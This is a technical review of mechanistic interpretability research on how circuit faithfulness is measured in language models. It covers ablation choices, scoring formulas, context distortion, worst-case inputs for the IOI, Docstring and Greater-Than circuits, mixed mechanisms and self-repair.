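Shi and colleagues' equivalence test counts the inputs on which a circuit outperforms the model but doesn't measure the size of each difference. Faithfulness scores measure that size, and most claims that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour rely on these scores. The best known is the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit. Such a score depends on the circuit, but also on how researchers ablate the rest of the model and turn the outputs into a single number.

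### Ways to score a circuit

Miller and colleagues express Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure as the percentage of the model's average logit difference, $F(M)$, that the circuit recovers:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does. A higher score means that it favours the right name more strongly than the model, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong name.

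This percentage treats a score of zero as no ability at all. That suits a logit difference but not accuracy, because guessing also gets some answers right. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore subtracts the score of the fully ablated model:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average score on the task and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Suppose a model answers 90% of three-way questions correctly, its circuit answers 60% correctly, and guessing gets 33%. The plain ratio is 67%, but the corrected ratio is 47%.

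A third measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next token $t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t) \log \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

Bayat Makou and colleagues measure faithfulness at the last position of the prompt, using a measure that is zero only if the circuit's and the model's output distributions are identical.

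Faithfulness scores above 100% are common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that they occur when the components outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, so removing them helps. In practice, researchers disagree about whether to count this in a circuit's favour. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two standard ways to summarise faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. One takes the area under the faithfulness curve, so results above 100% raise the score, while the other takes the area between the curve and 100%, so they count as errors.

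### Six choices behind an ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Original test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
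| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, another prompt's signal, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or particular ones | Particular ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean signals inside it. These tests are not equivalent. If researchers restore whole heads, the clean signals also reach later components through edges outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

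### The IOI circuit measured again

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating heads. Their test therefore kept connections that the circuit leaves out, such as those from the previous token heads straight to the name movers, and keeping whole nodes can inflate a score. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%. In their summary, they put the average near 150%. This is a problem for the circuit because ablating edges at the specified positions is the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim.

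Resampling gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also consistently lowered the score.

The circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues computed the mean over more three-name sentences, and they reproduced the 87% with only about four. They suspect that a mean over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. The small number may have been an accident, because the released code divides the requested number of prompts among the sentence templates. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") than on those that mention it second.

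Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. In the original test of the Docstring circuit, which resampled heads, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score depended heavily on the replacement value and was much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its diagram made the score drop sharply, so the circuit seems to do important work at positions the diagram omits.

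The other case is a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit's score fell to zero when the test used resampling instead of mean ablation. Mean ablation of the whole model reduces its accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling the whole model reduces it to 0%, because the replacement signals come from an athlete who plays a different sport and push the model towards that sport. Miller and colleagues do not regard this as a refutation, since the circuit's discoverers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

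The same sensitivity to the ablation method appears in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives models extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and evaluates the resulting circuits with resampling. Under mean ablation, its Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. In models without the extra training, the circuits that tolerated a change of ablation method generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that the problem grows as researchers ablate more of the model.

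Some findings do hold across different ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Ablating a set of heads reduced its accuracy on these sums to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. This happened with zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt. But the experiment ablated only a few heads, whereas a faithfulness test ablates nearly all of the model.

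### Averaging before or after taking the percentage

Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% by averaging the logit difference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the model, and dividing the circuit's average by the model's. Another method is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Miller and colleagues consider this the more natural measure, and it gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

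Suppose there are only two prompts:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.25 | 137.5% |

The same circuit seems to fall slightly short when we divide the averages (3.25/3.5, or 93%) but to overshoot by a wide margin when we average the percentages (137.5%).

If we add a third prompt on which the model is almost undecided, with a logit difference of 0.01, and the circuit's logit difference is 1, the ratio of averages rises only to 107%. But the circuit scores 10,000% on that prompt, which raises the average percentage to 3,425%. Miller and colleagues did find prompts that scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such a score can come from a circuit that is off by about one logit on a prompt where the model has hardly any preference.

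Both averages have flaws. Dividing after averaging lets an overshoot on one prompt offset a shortfall on another, while dividing before averaging gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, avoids the outliers, but for the IOI circuit it was still as wide as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model much better on average than on individual sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found ordinary task inputs on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

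### The ablation partly defines the task

A circuit can score low under one ablation and high under another, and both scores can be correct. Miller and colleagues show why with the Tracr model that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". Because the model is a compiled program, they could check what each edge carries.

The model uses one MLP layer and one attention head. An edge runs from the input directly to the head, which uses it only for the position of each token. These positions are the same in every prompt of a given length, so resampling preserves them and the head works as before. Zero ablation deletes the positions, and the head fails. The edge is therefore unnecessary under resampling but essential under zero ablation.

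Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, which is correct under zero ablation. But they tested three discovery methods that used resampling or approximated it, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered this circuit perfectly.

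They conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. The edge belongs in the circuit if working out token positions is part of computing the proportion, but not if the positions are taken as given. Similarly, under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that tendency in place, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

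The choice of prompts used to compute the mean matters for the same reason. Miller and colleagues agreed with a reader of their summary that a mean over ordinary web text should work about as well as zero ablation, because it wouldn't preserve the structure of the IOI sentences either. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it names the dataset.

Resampling can also miss a component that is critical to the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that this happens when the component's signal varies between pairs of prompts but is the same for the clean and corrupted prompts within each pair, so patching it changes nothing.

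### Signals the model would never produce

Ablation can also put a model into a state that no real prompt would cause. A head's input is a sum of terms. In a circuit test, some of these terms come from one prompt and the rest from another prompt or an average, so the sum may be unrealistic even if each term is realistic.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a disc to show how combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural states form a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. They also tested three common types of intervention on real networks and found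 departures from the natural states in all three.

Leaving the natural range doesn't always matter. The output doesn't change if later layers don't respond to the direction in which a signal has moved. Leaving the range does harm when the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and this pathway happens to produce the expected answer. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure does harm depends on what the researcher claims.

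*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives evidence that pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the full model lacks. It replicates a method that trains transformers with mostly zero weights and then prunes them to find small circuits. In one task, the prompts paired a name with an action, and the correct next word was "he" or "she". The replication replaced these with nonsense targets, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning with zero ablation still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced these targets with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but the full model could not do the nonsense task.

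Even on the real task, one pruned circuit worked differently from the model, and its score alone did not show the difference. In the full model, an attention head attended from the last token back to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, but it still got the right answer because the parts of its output that remained after pruning responded only to names.

### Can the worse circuit get the higher score?

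If ablation changes the conditions under which a circuit operates, it may also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change in conditions "context distortion". *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

The experiment used 14 tasks. Four have published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and a task in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic models with known circuits. Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, under resampling, mean or zero ablation. Its held-out behaviour $Q$ was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, always under resampling ablation. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share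 of valid years. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher $Q$ has the lower $F$. Both circuits in a pair were the same size, so neither could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

The values of $Q$ for the published circuits vary widely. The IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small in 99.00% of cases, although Shi and colleagues found that its logit difference is usually smaller than the model's. The Greater-Than circuit gave a valid year in 99.67% of cases, but the Docstring circuit agreed with its model in only 34.00%. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits therefore reproduce the model's choices well under resampling, even if they don't reproduce its confidence.

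In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping some of the published circuit's edges for others. They used no discovery method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. With resampling, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits for the four published tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when $F$ used zero ablation, and in the misranked pairs the circuit with the better $F$ was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Mean ablation did worse than zero ablation when they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions, misranking 33.9% of pairs rather than 3.9%.

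The second experiment used circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges much as Edge Pruning does. On the four published tasks, the misranking rate under resampling ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG.

### How much the misrankings show

A circuit runs only when something replaces the rest of the model, so it has no behaviour under natural conditions for $Q$ to measure. The 53.4% rate on Greater-Than comes from comparing scores under zero ablation with scores under resampling. If the two ablations define different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue, a circuit can be better at one and worse at the other without any error in the ranking. The result still shows that a zero-ablation score is a very poor guide to how circuits behave under resampling.

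When both scores use resampling, both distort the circuit in the same kind of way, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. One difference is that $Q$ compares top answers while $F$ compares whole distributions. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has the right top answer but a KL divergence of 0.69. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has the wrong top answer but a divergence of only 0.007. The first circuit scores better on $Q$, but many people would say the second is closer to the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree in this way.

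They also tried replacing KL with the logit difference and with a difference in probabilities. On the discovered circuits for the four published tasks, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs under resampling and the probability difference misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL. The problem is therefore not specific to KL, although the two alternatives, like KL, do not compare top answers.

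Chance probably also explains part of the misranking rate. Each circuit was run on 100 held-out prompts three times, with different replacement signals. The median loss among misranked pairs of discovered circuits was 0.67 percentage points under resampling, which is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Geng and colleagues counted any measurable difference as a misranking, even if it was not statistically significant. About a third of EAP-IG's misranked pairs came from Greater-Than, where its circuits averaged 99.70% and had almost no room to differ. Only 36 of roughly 5,300 pairs from all four methods were misranked with a loss of at least five points. A researcher who picks the discovered circuit with the best KL score under resampling will rarely lose much by this measure.

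Geng and colleagues tested the role of distortion more directly by restoring some of the missing context for 100 misranked pairs. Each pair had to show a loss of at least 0.5 points and a misranking by KL on both the original and held-out prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections outside the circuits, supplying the signals that the intact model produces on the same prompt. They started with sets covering about 80% of the eligible groups and worked down to 5%. For 96 pairs, at least one set reversed the ranking on both the original and held-out prompts. For 60 pairs, a set covering 5% of the groups was enough, typically one containing the inputs to a single component.

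This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the error, because the study had no matched random controls. If the same search could turn correctly ranked pairs into misranked ones just as often, the result would show only that rankings of similar circuits are fragile. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the missing controls and caution that the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself.

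### Does a sensitive score count against circuits?

A reader of Miller and colleagues' summary objected that every sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation. For example, anyone who wants to know what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed, and said this was what they had meant by the ablation determining the task. On this view, conflicting scores aren't a problem for circuits as long as researchers say which task they mean, just as a car's fuel consumption can differ between motorways and city streets.

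The reply works well for the choice between zero ablation and resampling. The position edge in the Tracr model is necessary for one clearly defined task and unnecessary for another, though the model's mechanism is the same in both. The reply works less well for the choice between mean ablation and resampling, which researchers often use to answer the same question. Because the model is nonlinear, neither method gives the average result over all possible replacements, which is arguably what researchers want to know.

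The reply also doesn't cover the order of averaging or the number of prompts behind a mean, which affect the score's precision and meaning but not the task. A precise claim doesn't always help the circuit, either. Wang and colleagues precisely specified their circuit's edges and token positions, and when Miller and colleagues tested exactly those edges and positions, the circuit overshot the model by about half. That counts against this circuit as an account of how strongly GPT-2 small favours the right name.

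Context distortion remains even when the question is clear. Commenting on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one researcher explained that a circuit search can exploit this distortion by finding, among thousands of ablated nodes, a combination whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The proposed remedy is to ablate subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. The subsets can be random or chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. If the nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant to the task, the circuit should work whichever of them are running. The adversary needs limits, though, because if it could choose freely for every prompt, it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

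## Does one circuit cover every input of the task?

A circuit can match the model's average score and still fail on many prompts, and the average doesn't show whether those failures are scattered or all come from one kind of sentence. The average also depends on which sentences researchers happened to write. Conmy and colleagues' IOI prompts fill templates from fixed lists, with only eight things to give, such as a ring, a kiss or a basketball. The model may process these sentences in different ways, even though people see them as a single task.

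### Searching for the worst prompts

De Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits differ most from their models. They used resampling ablation to run each circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and measured the KL divergence of its output from the model's. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of $D$ would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of $e^{-D}$.

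Clean and corrupted prompts were paired in two ways. In the matched version, the two prompts differ only as they did in the original datasets, so both prompts in an IOI pair have the same place and object. In the free version, any corrupted prompt can go with any clean one.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Free: mean | Free: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
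| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the matched results, the IOI circuit's worst divergence is 15 times its mean, so the average gives little indication of how badly the circuit can fail. If the model were certain of a token, the circuit would give that token a probability of 55% at the mean divergence and 0.015% at the worst. Only about one pair in 10,000 has a divergence above 5.34, but the sentences in these pairs are ordinary. In one of them, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and "Steven gave a kiss to". The model's top answer is "Alicia" and the circuit's is "Steven". In all ten of the worst matched pairs that de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit's top answer is the repeated name instead of the other one.

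Eight of those ten sentences involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. In the free version, prompts with kisses and necklaces again did especially badly at the highest percentiles. De Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit that are otherwise inactive. This is still a guess, and the wording or the gender of the names could matter as much as the romantic objects. All ten of the worst matched sentences also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at", and in the ten worst free pairs the right answer is always a woman's name while the corrupted prompt has only men's names.

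De Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by arguing that Wang and colleagues' explanation of the circuit doesn't involve the place or object, so changing them shouldn't matter. This makes free pairing a fair test of the explanation. But the IOI circuit already performs poorly on average with free pairing, so the problem is visible without looking at the worst cases. Some of the failures also depend on the replacement signals. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit answered "file", which does not appear in the clean prompt.

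The Greater-Than circuit covers its inputs much better. Even on its ten worst free pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The worst cases are predictable. For example, a start year of 1694 leaves only five valid endings, while the corrupted year 1601 allows almost any. Shi and colleagues found that a version of this circuit beats the model on only 7% of inputs, so it seems to do slightly worse than the model on many inputs.

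Sampling can bound how common bad failures are, but not how bad the worst one is. The worst result among $n$ independently sampled prompts is at least as bad as the 95th percentile with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which reaches 95% at $n = 59$. A sample of that size would probably still miss a failure that occurs on one prompt in a million. Under the stricter standard in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit is input-robust if, with the replacement signals fixed, its output provably stays within a distance $\delta$ of the model's for every input in a continuous region. If the region consists of small balls around chosen examples, the guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but a sentence with a new object could easily fall outside the balls.

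### A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms

Good coverage doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism, either. Many discovery methods score each edge on every prompt and average the scores, which treats all the prompts as examples of one computation. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false by mixing two tasks in one dataset and using EAP-IG to find a single circuit with 5% of the model's edges.

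One mixture combined addition with entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches the fully ablated one.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
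| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although the two single-task circuits were nearly useless on each other's prompts. Both single-task circuits contained 28% of the mixed circuit's edges, while 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily take it for one mechanism. This doesn't happen with every mixture and method. When Rai and colleagues used EAP on the same two tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

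### Testing an IOI circuit on other versions of IOI

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a model can also use several mechanisms for a single task. They wrote versions of IOI that changed the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person, added an extra sentence, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". They made similar variants of three other tasks. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from the other variants.

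If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the score of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than resampling the test prompts would explain. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For the 21 IOI pairs, they transferred in both directions for 3, in one direction for 14, and in neither for 4.

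Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer may only mean that one circuit contains the other's mechanism. Three of the four IOI failures were between names and letter labels, one in each model:

| Model | Letter prompts: name circuit | Letter prompts: letter circuit | Name prompts: letter circuit | Name prompts: name circuit |
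|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 56% | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78% | 92% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76% | 84% | 66% | 93% |

Difficulty can't explain the Llama result, since that model answers both kinds of prompt perfectly. But each circuit still recovers most of the behaviour on the other variant, so the mechanisms probably overlap a lot. Each circuit is also limited to a fixed 5% of edges, so it may fail to transfer because the edges it needs ranked just below the cutoff.

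In GPT-2 small, whether a circuit worked on both name orders depended on which order it was found on. Researchers call sentences like "Mary and John … John gave" ABBA and sentences like "John and Mary … John gave" BABA, where A is the indirect object. When Rai and colleagues scored edges by ablating them directly, the BABA circuit scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts. A researcher who started with ABBA sentences would have concluded that the two orders need different circuits, even though the BABA circuit covers both.

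### Letting the data define the groups

Rai and colleagues propose grouping a task's prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution score. They then cluster prompts with similar sets and run an ordinary discovery method on each cluster, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which prompts belong together.

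The method separates different tasks well. On a GPT-2 mixture of IOI and sequence completion, each of the seven clusters contained prompts from only one task. The method also separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. For four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, but random groups of prompts gave a similar boundary for two. On the other pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many variants to expect within a task, because the algorithm's automatic rule produced too many clusters. For now, the clusters are more useful for suggesting where mechanisms differ than for establishing that they do.

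*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) goes further and traces a circuit for every prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and looks for what made each one attend where it does. It splits the output of every earlier component into directions and removes the most influential ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed directions are the signals that caused the attention. The method then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

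Franco and colleagues traced the circuits for IOI prompts with both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear families, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed smaller families according to wording. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

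The two GPT-2 families use many of the same heads, but name mover 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In a BABA sentence, four heads mark the indirect object with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to the marked name. In an ABBA sentence, where the indirect object comes first, the signals reflect more general features of the sentence's structure. Franco and colleagues had another language model write these descriptions, and they consider them suggestive rather than conclusive.

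### When both names are repeated

The IOI circuit also carries over to prompts on which its published explanation should fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts with a sentence such as "Mary was happy" inserted before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so a circuit that discards repeated names would have no answer left. GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" about 89% of the time. The paper also includes a harder version that mentions Mary three times.

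| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model on both new kinds of prompt, but this is an artefact of the test. On ordinary prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's paths into the duplicate token heads start only at the second "John", and ablation removes the paths from every other word. The circuit therefore receives information only about the repeated "John", which is always the wrong answer, and suppresses that name. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but strongly favours "John" in the circuit.

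Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus only 10 new edges for each extra mention of "Mary". The added edges make the circuit suppress "Mary" as well, which lowers its logit difference and brings it closer to the model's. How the model chooses between the two repeated names is only partly clear. Previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the extended circuit do better when that name is "Mary".

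Rai and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small agree with this. On their extra-sentence variant, which also repeats both names, the ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 and the variant's own circuit scored 0.56.

Reusing the same heads is a fairly weak kind of agreement, though, because a head can do different things on different prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified a circuit for each prompt separately, across six tasks and five models, and measured how much of each circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. The median was 88.6% when the parts were heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. One set of heads may therefore cover a task even if no small set of neurons does.

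### Is the circuit wrong, or the task too broad?

When a circuit fails on some prompts, it may lack parts that the model uses throughout the task, or the model may handle those prompts by a different mechanism. The replacement signals could also cause the failure. This explanation is the easiest to check because researchers can keep the clean prompt and try many corrupted ones. If the failure occurs with only a few of them, as the "file" cases suggest for Docstring, the clean prompt is probably not the problem.

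When a circuit fails on some prompts, the circuit may be wrong or the task may be too broad. Researchers can distinguish these cases by finding a new circuit on the failing prompts, then testing both circuits on those prompts and on the ones where the old circuit works. If the new circuit works on both groups, the old one was incomplete. If each circuit works only on its own group, the model probably uses two mechanisms for the task. A circuit found on all the prompts together may combine both mechanisms, so researchers would have to remove parts of it to find out. If it does combine them, some parts should matter only to one group and others only to the other.

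By this standard, the prompts that repeat both names point to an incomplete circuit, since the model handles them with the whole original circuit plus a few more edges. Within IOI, the best candidate for two separate mechanisms is the pair of prompt types that use names and letter labels. The romantic sentences could reflect either an incomplete circuit or a second mechanism, because de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did not look for a circuit on those sentences alone.

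Swapping internal signals between groups is a more direct test. Bayat Makou and colleagues combined this swapping with transfer tests and checked the approach on small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules. It detected the difference in the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different components.

Swapping signals between the two name orders should show whether they share a mechanism. Wang and colleagues' explanation includes a signal for which position to avoid, and that position changes when the names change places. Head 9.9 could therefore receive opposite signals in ABBA and BABA sentences even if the mechanism is the same. If so, giving it the signal from the other order should make the model choose the wrong name. If the orders use unrelated mechanisms, the swap should have no such consistent effect. When Wang and colleagues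 inverted the position signal, the model did favour the wrong name, which supports a shared mechanism for at least part of the circuit. This result doesn't explain the extra "second item" signals that Franco and colleagues found in BABA sentences. Franco and colleagues also did not test whether the circuit from one family works on the other's prompts.

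## Is the ability located in the circuit?

A circuit that can do a task alone may not be the only part of the model that can. To test whether an ability is located in a circuit, researchers knock the circuit out and measure what the rest of the model can still do. This can test three different claims. The strongest is that removing the circuit destroys the ability. A more modest claim is that removing it does more damage than removing other parts of the same size. The third, specificity, is that the damage should fall mainly on this task rather than on others. Researchers can check this by testing whether removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

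A model can need a part for a task even if the ability isn't located in that part. GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task without its first MLP layer, but that layer processes every token of every prompt, so few people would say that the ability to identify indirect objects is located there. In Shi and colleagues' tests, all four circuits from trained models mattered more than random edges outside them, but three failed the independence test.

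### Self-repair

Knock-outs are hard to interpret because the rest of the model responds to them. The best-known case is the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which limited the damage to 5% when all three name movers were knocked out. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so that the network learns to work without them.

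McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. In most layers it was smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

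$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated part's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

McGrath and colleagues measured this on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. After ablations in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Backups account for only part of this. Some late MLP layers normally push the top answer down, and they push less when an earlier layer stops promoting it. Suppose one part adds $x$ to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first part removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although nothing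 has taken over the first part's function. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from this weaker pushing.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was very uneven. When a given head was removed, later parts of the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Some of this self-repair comes from normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. They roughly estimated that this alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found that the backup name movers copy names on more general text when nothing has been ablated, so these heads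 are "backups" only for IOI.

Some newer models have a related mechanism that is always active. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The size of the correction depends on how much the previous layer contributed, so ablating a layer probably also removes some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so this mechanism can't explain its backup name movers.

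### Why removing one part at a time is misleading

Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer. Route A gives the answer a lead of 3 logits. Route B contributes nothing while Route A is working, but supplies 2.1 logits when Route A is removed. That is 70% of Route A's contribution, the same proportion that McGrath and colleagues observed.

| Removed | Remaining lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
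| A | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3.0 |

Removing one route at a time makes A look minor and B irrelevant, although together they account for the whole ability. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, but knocking it out leaves 70% of the ability intact. The knock-out destroys the ability only if the circuit also includes B. The circuit therefore has to include B if the claim is about where the ability is located, but not if it is only about how the model normally does the task.

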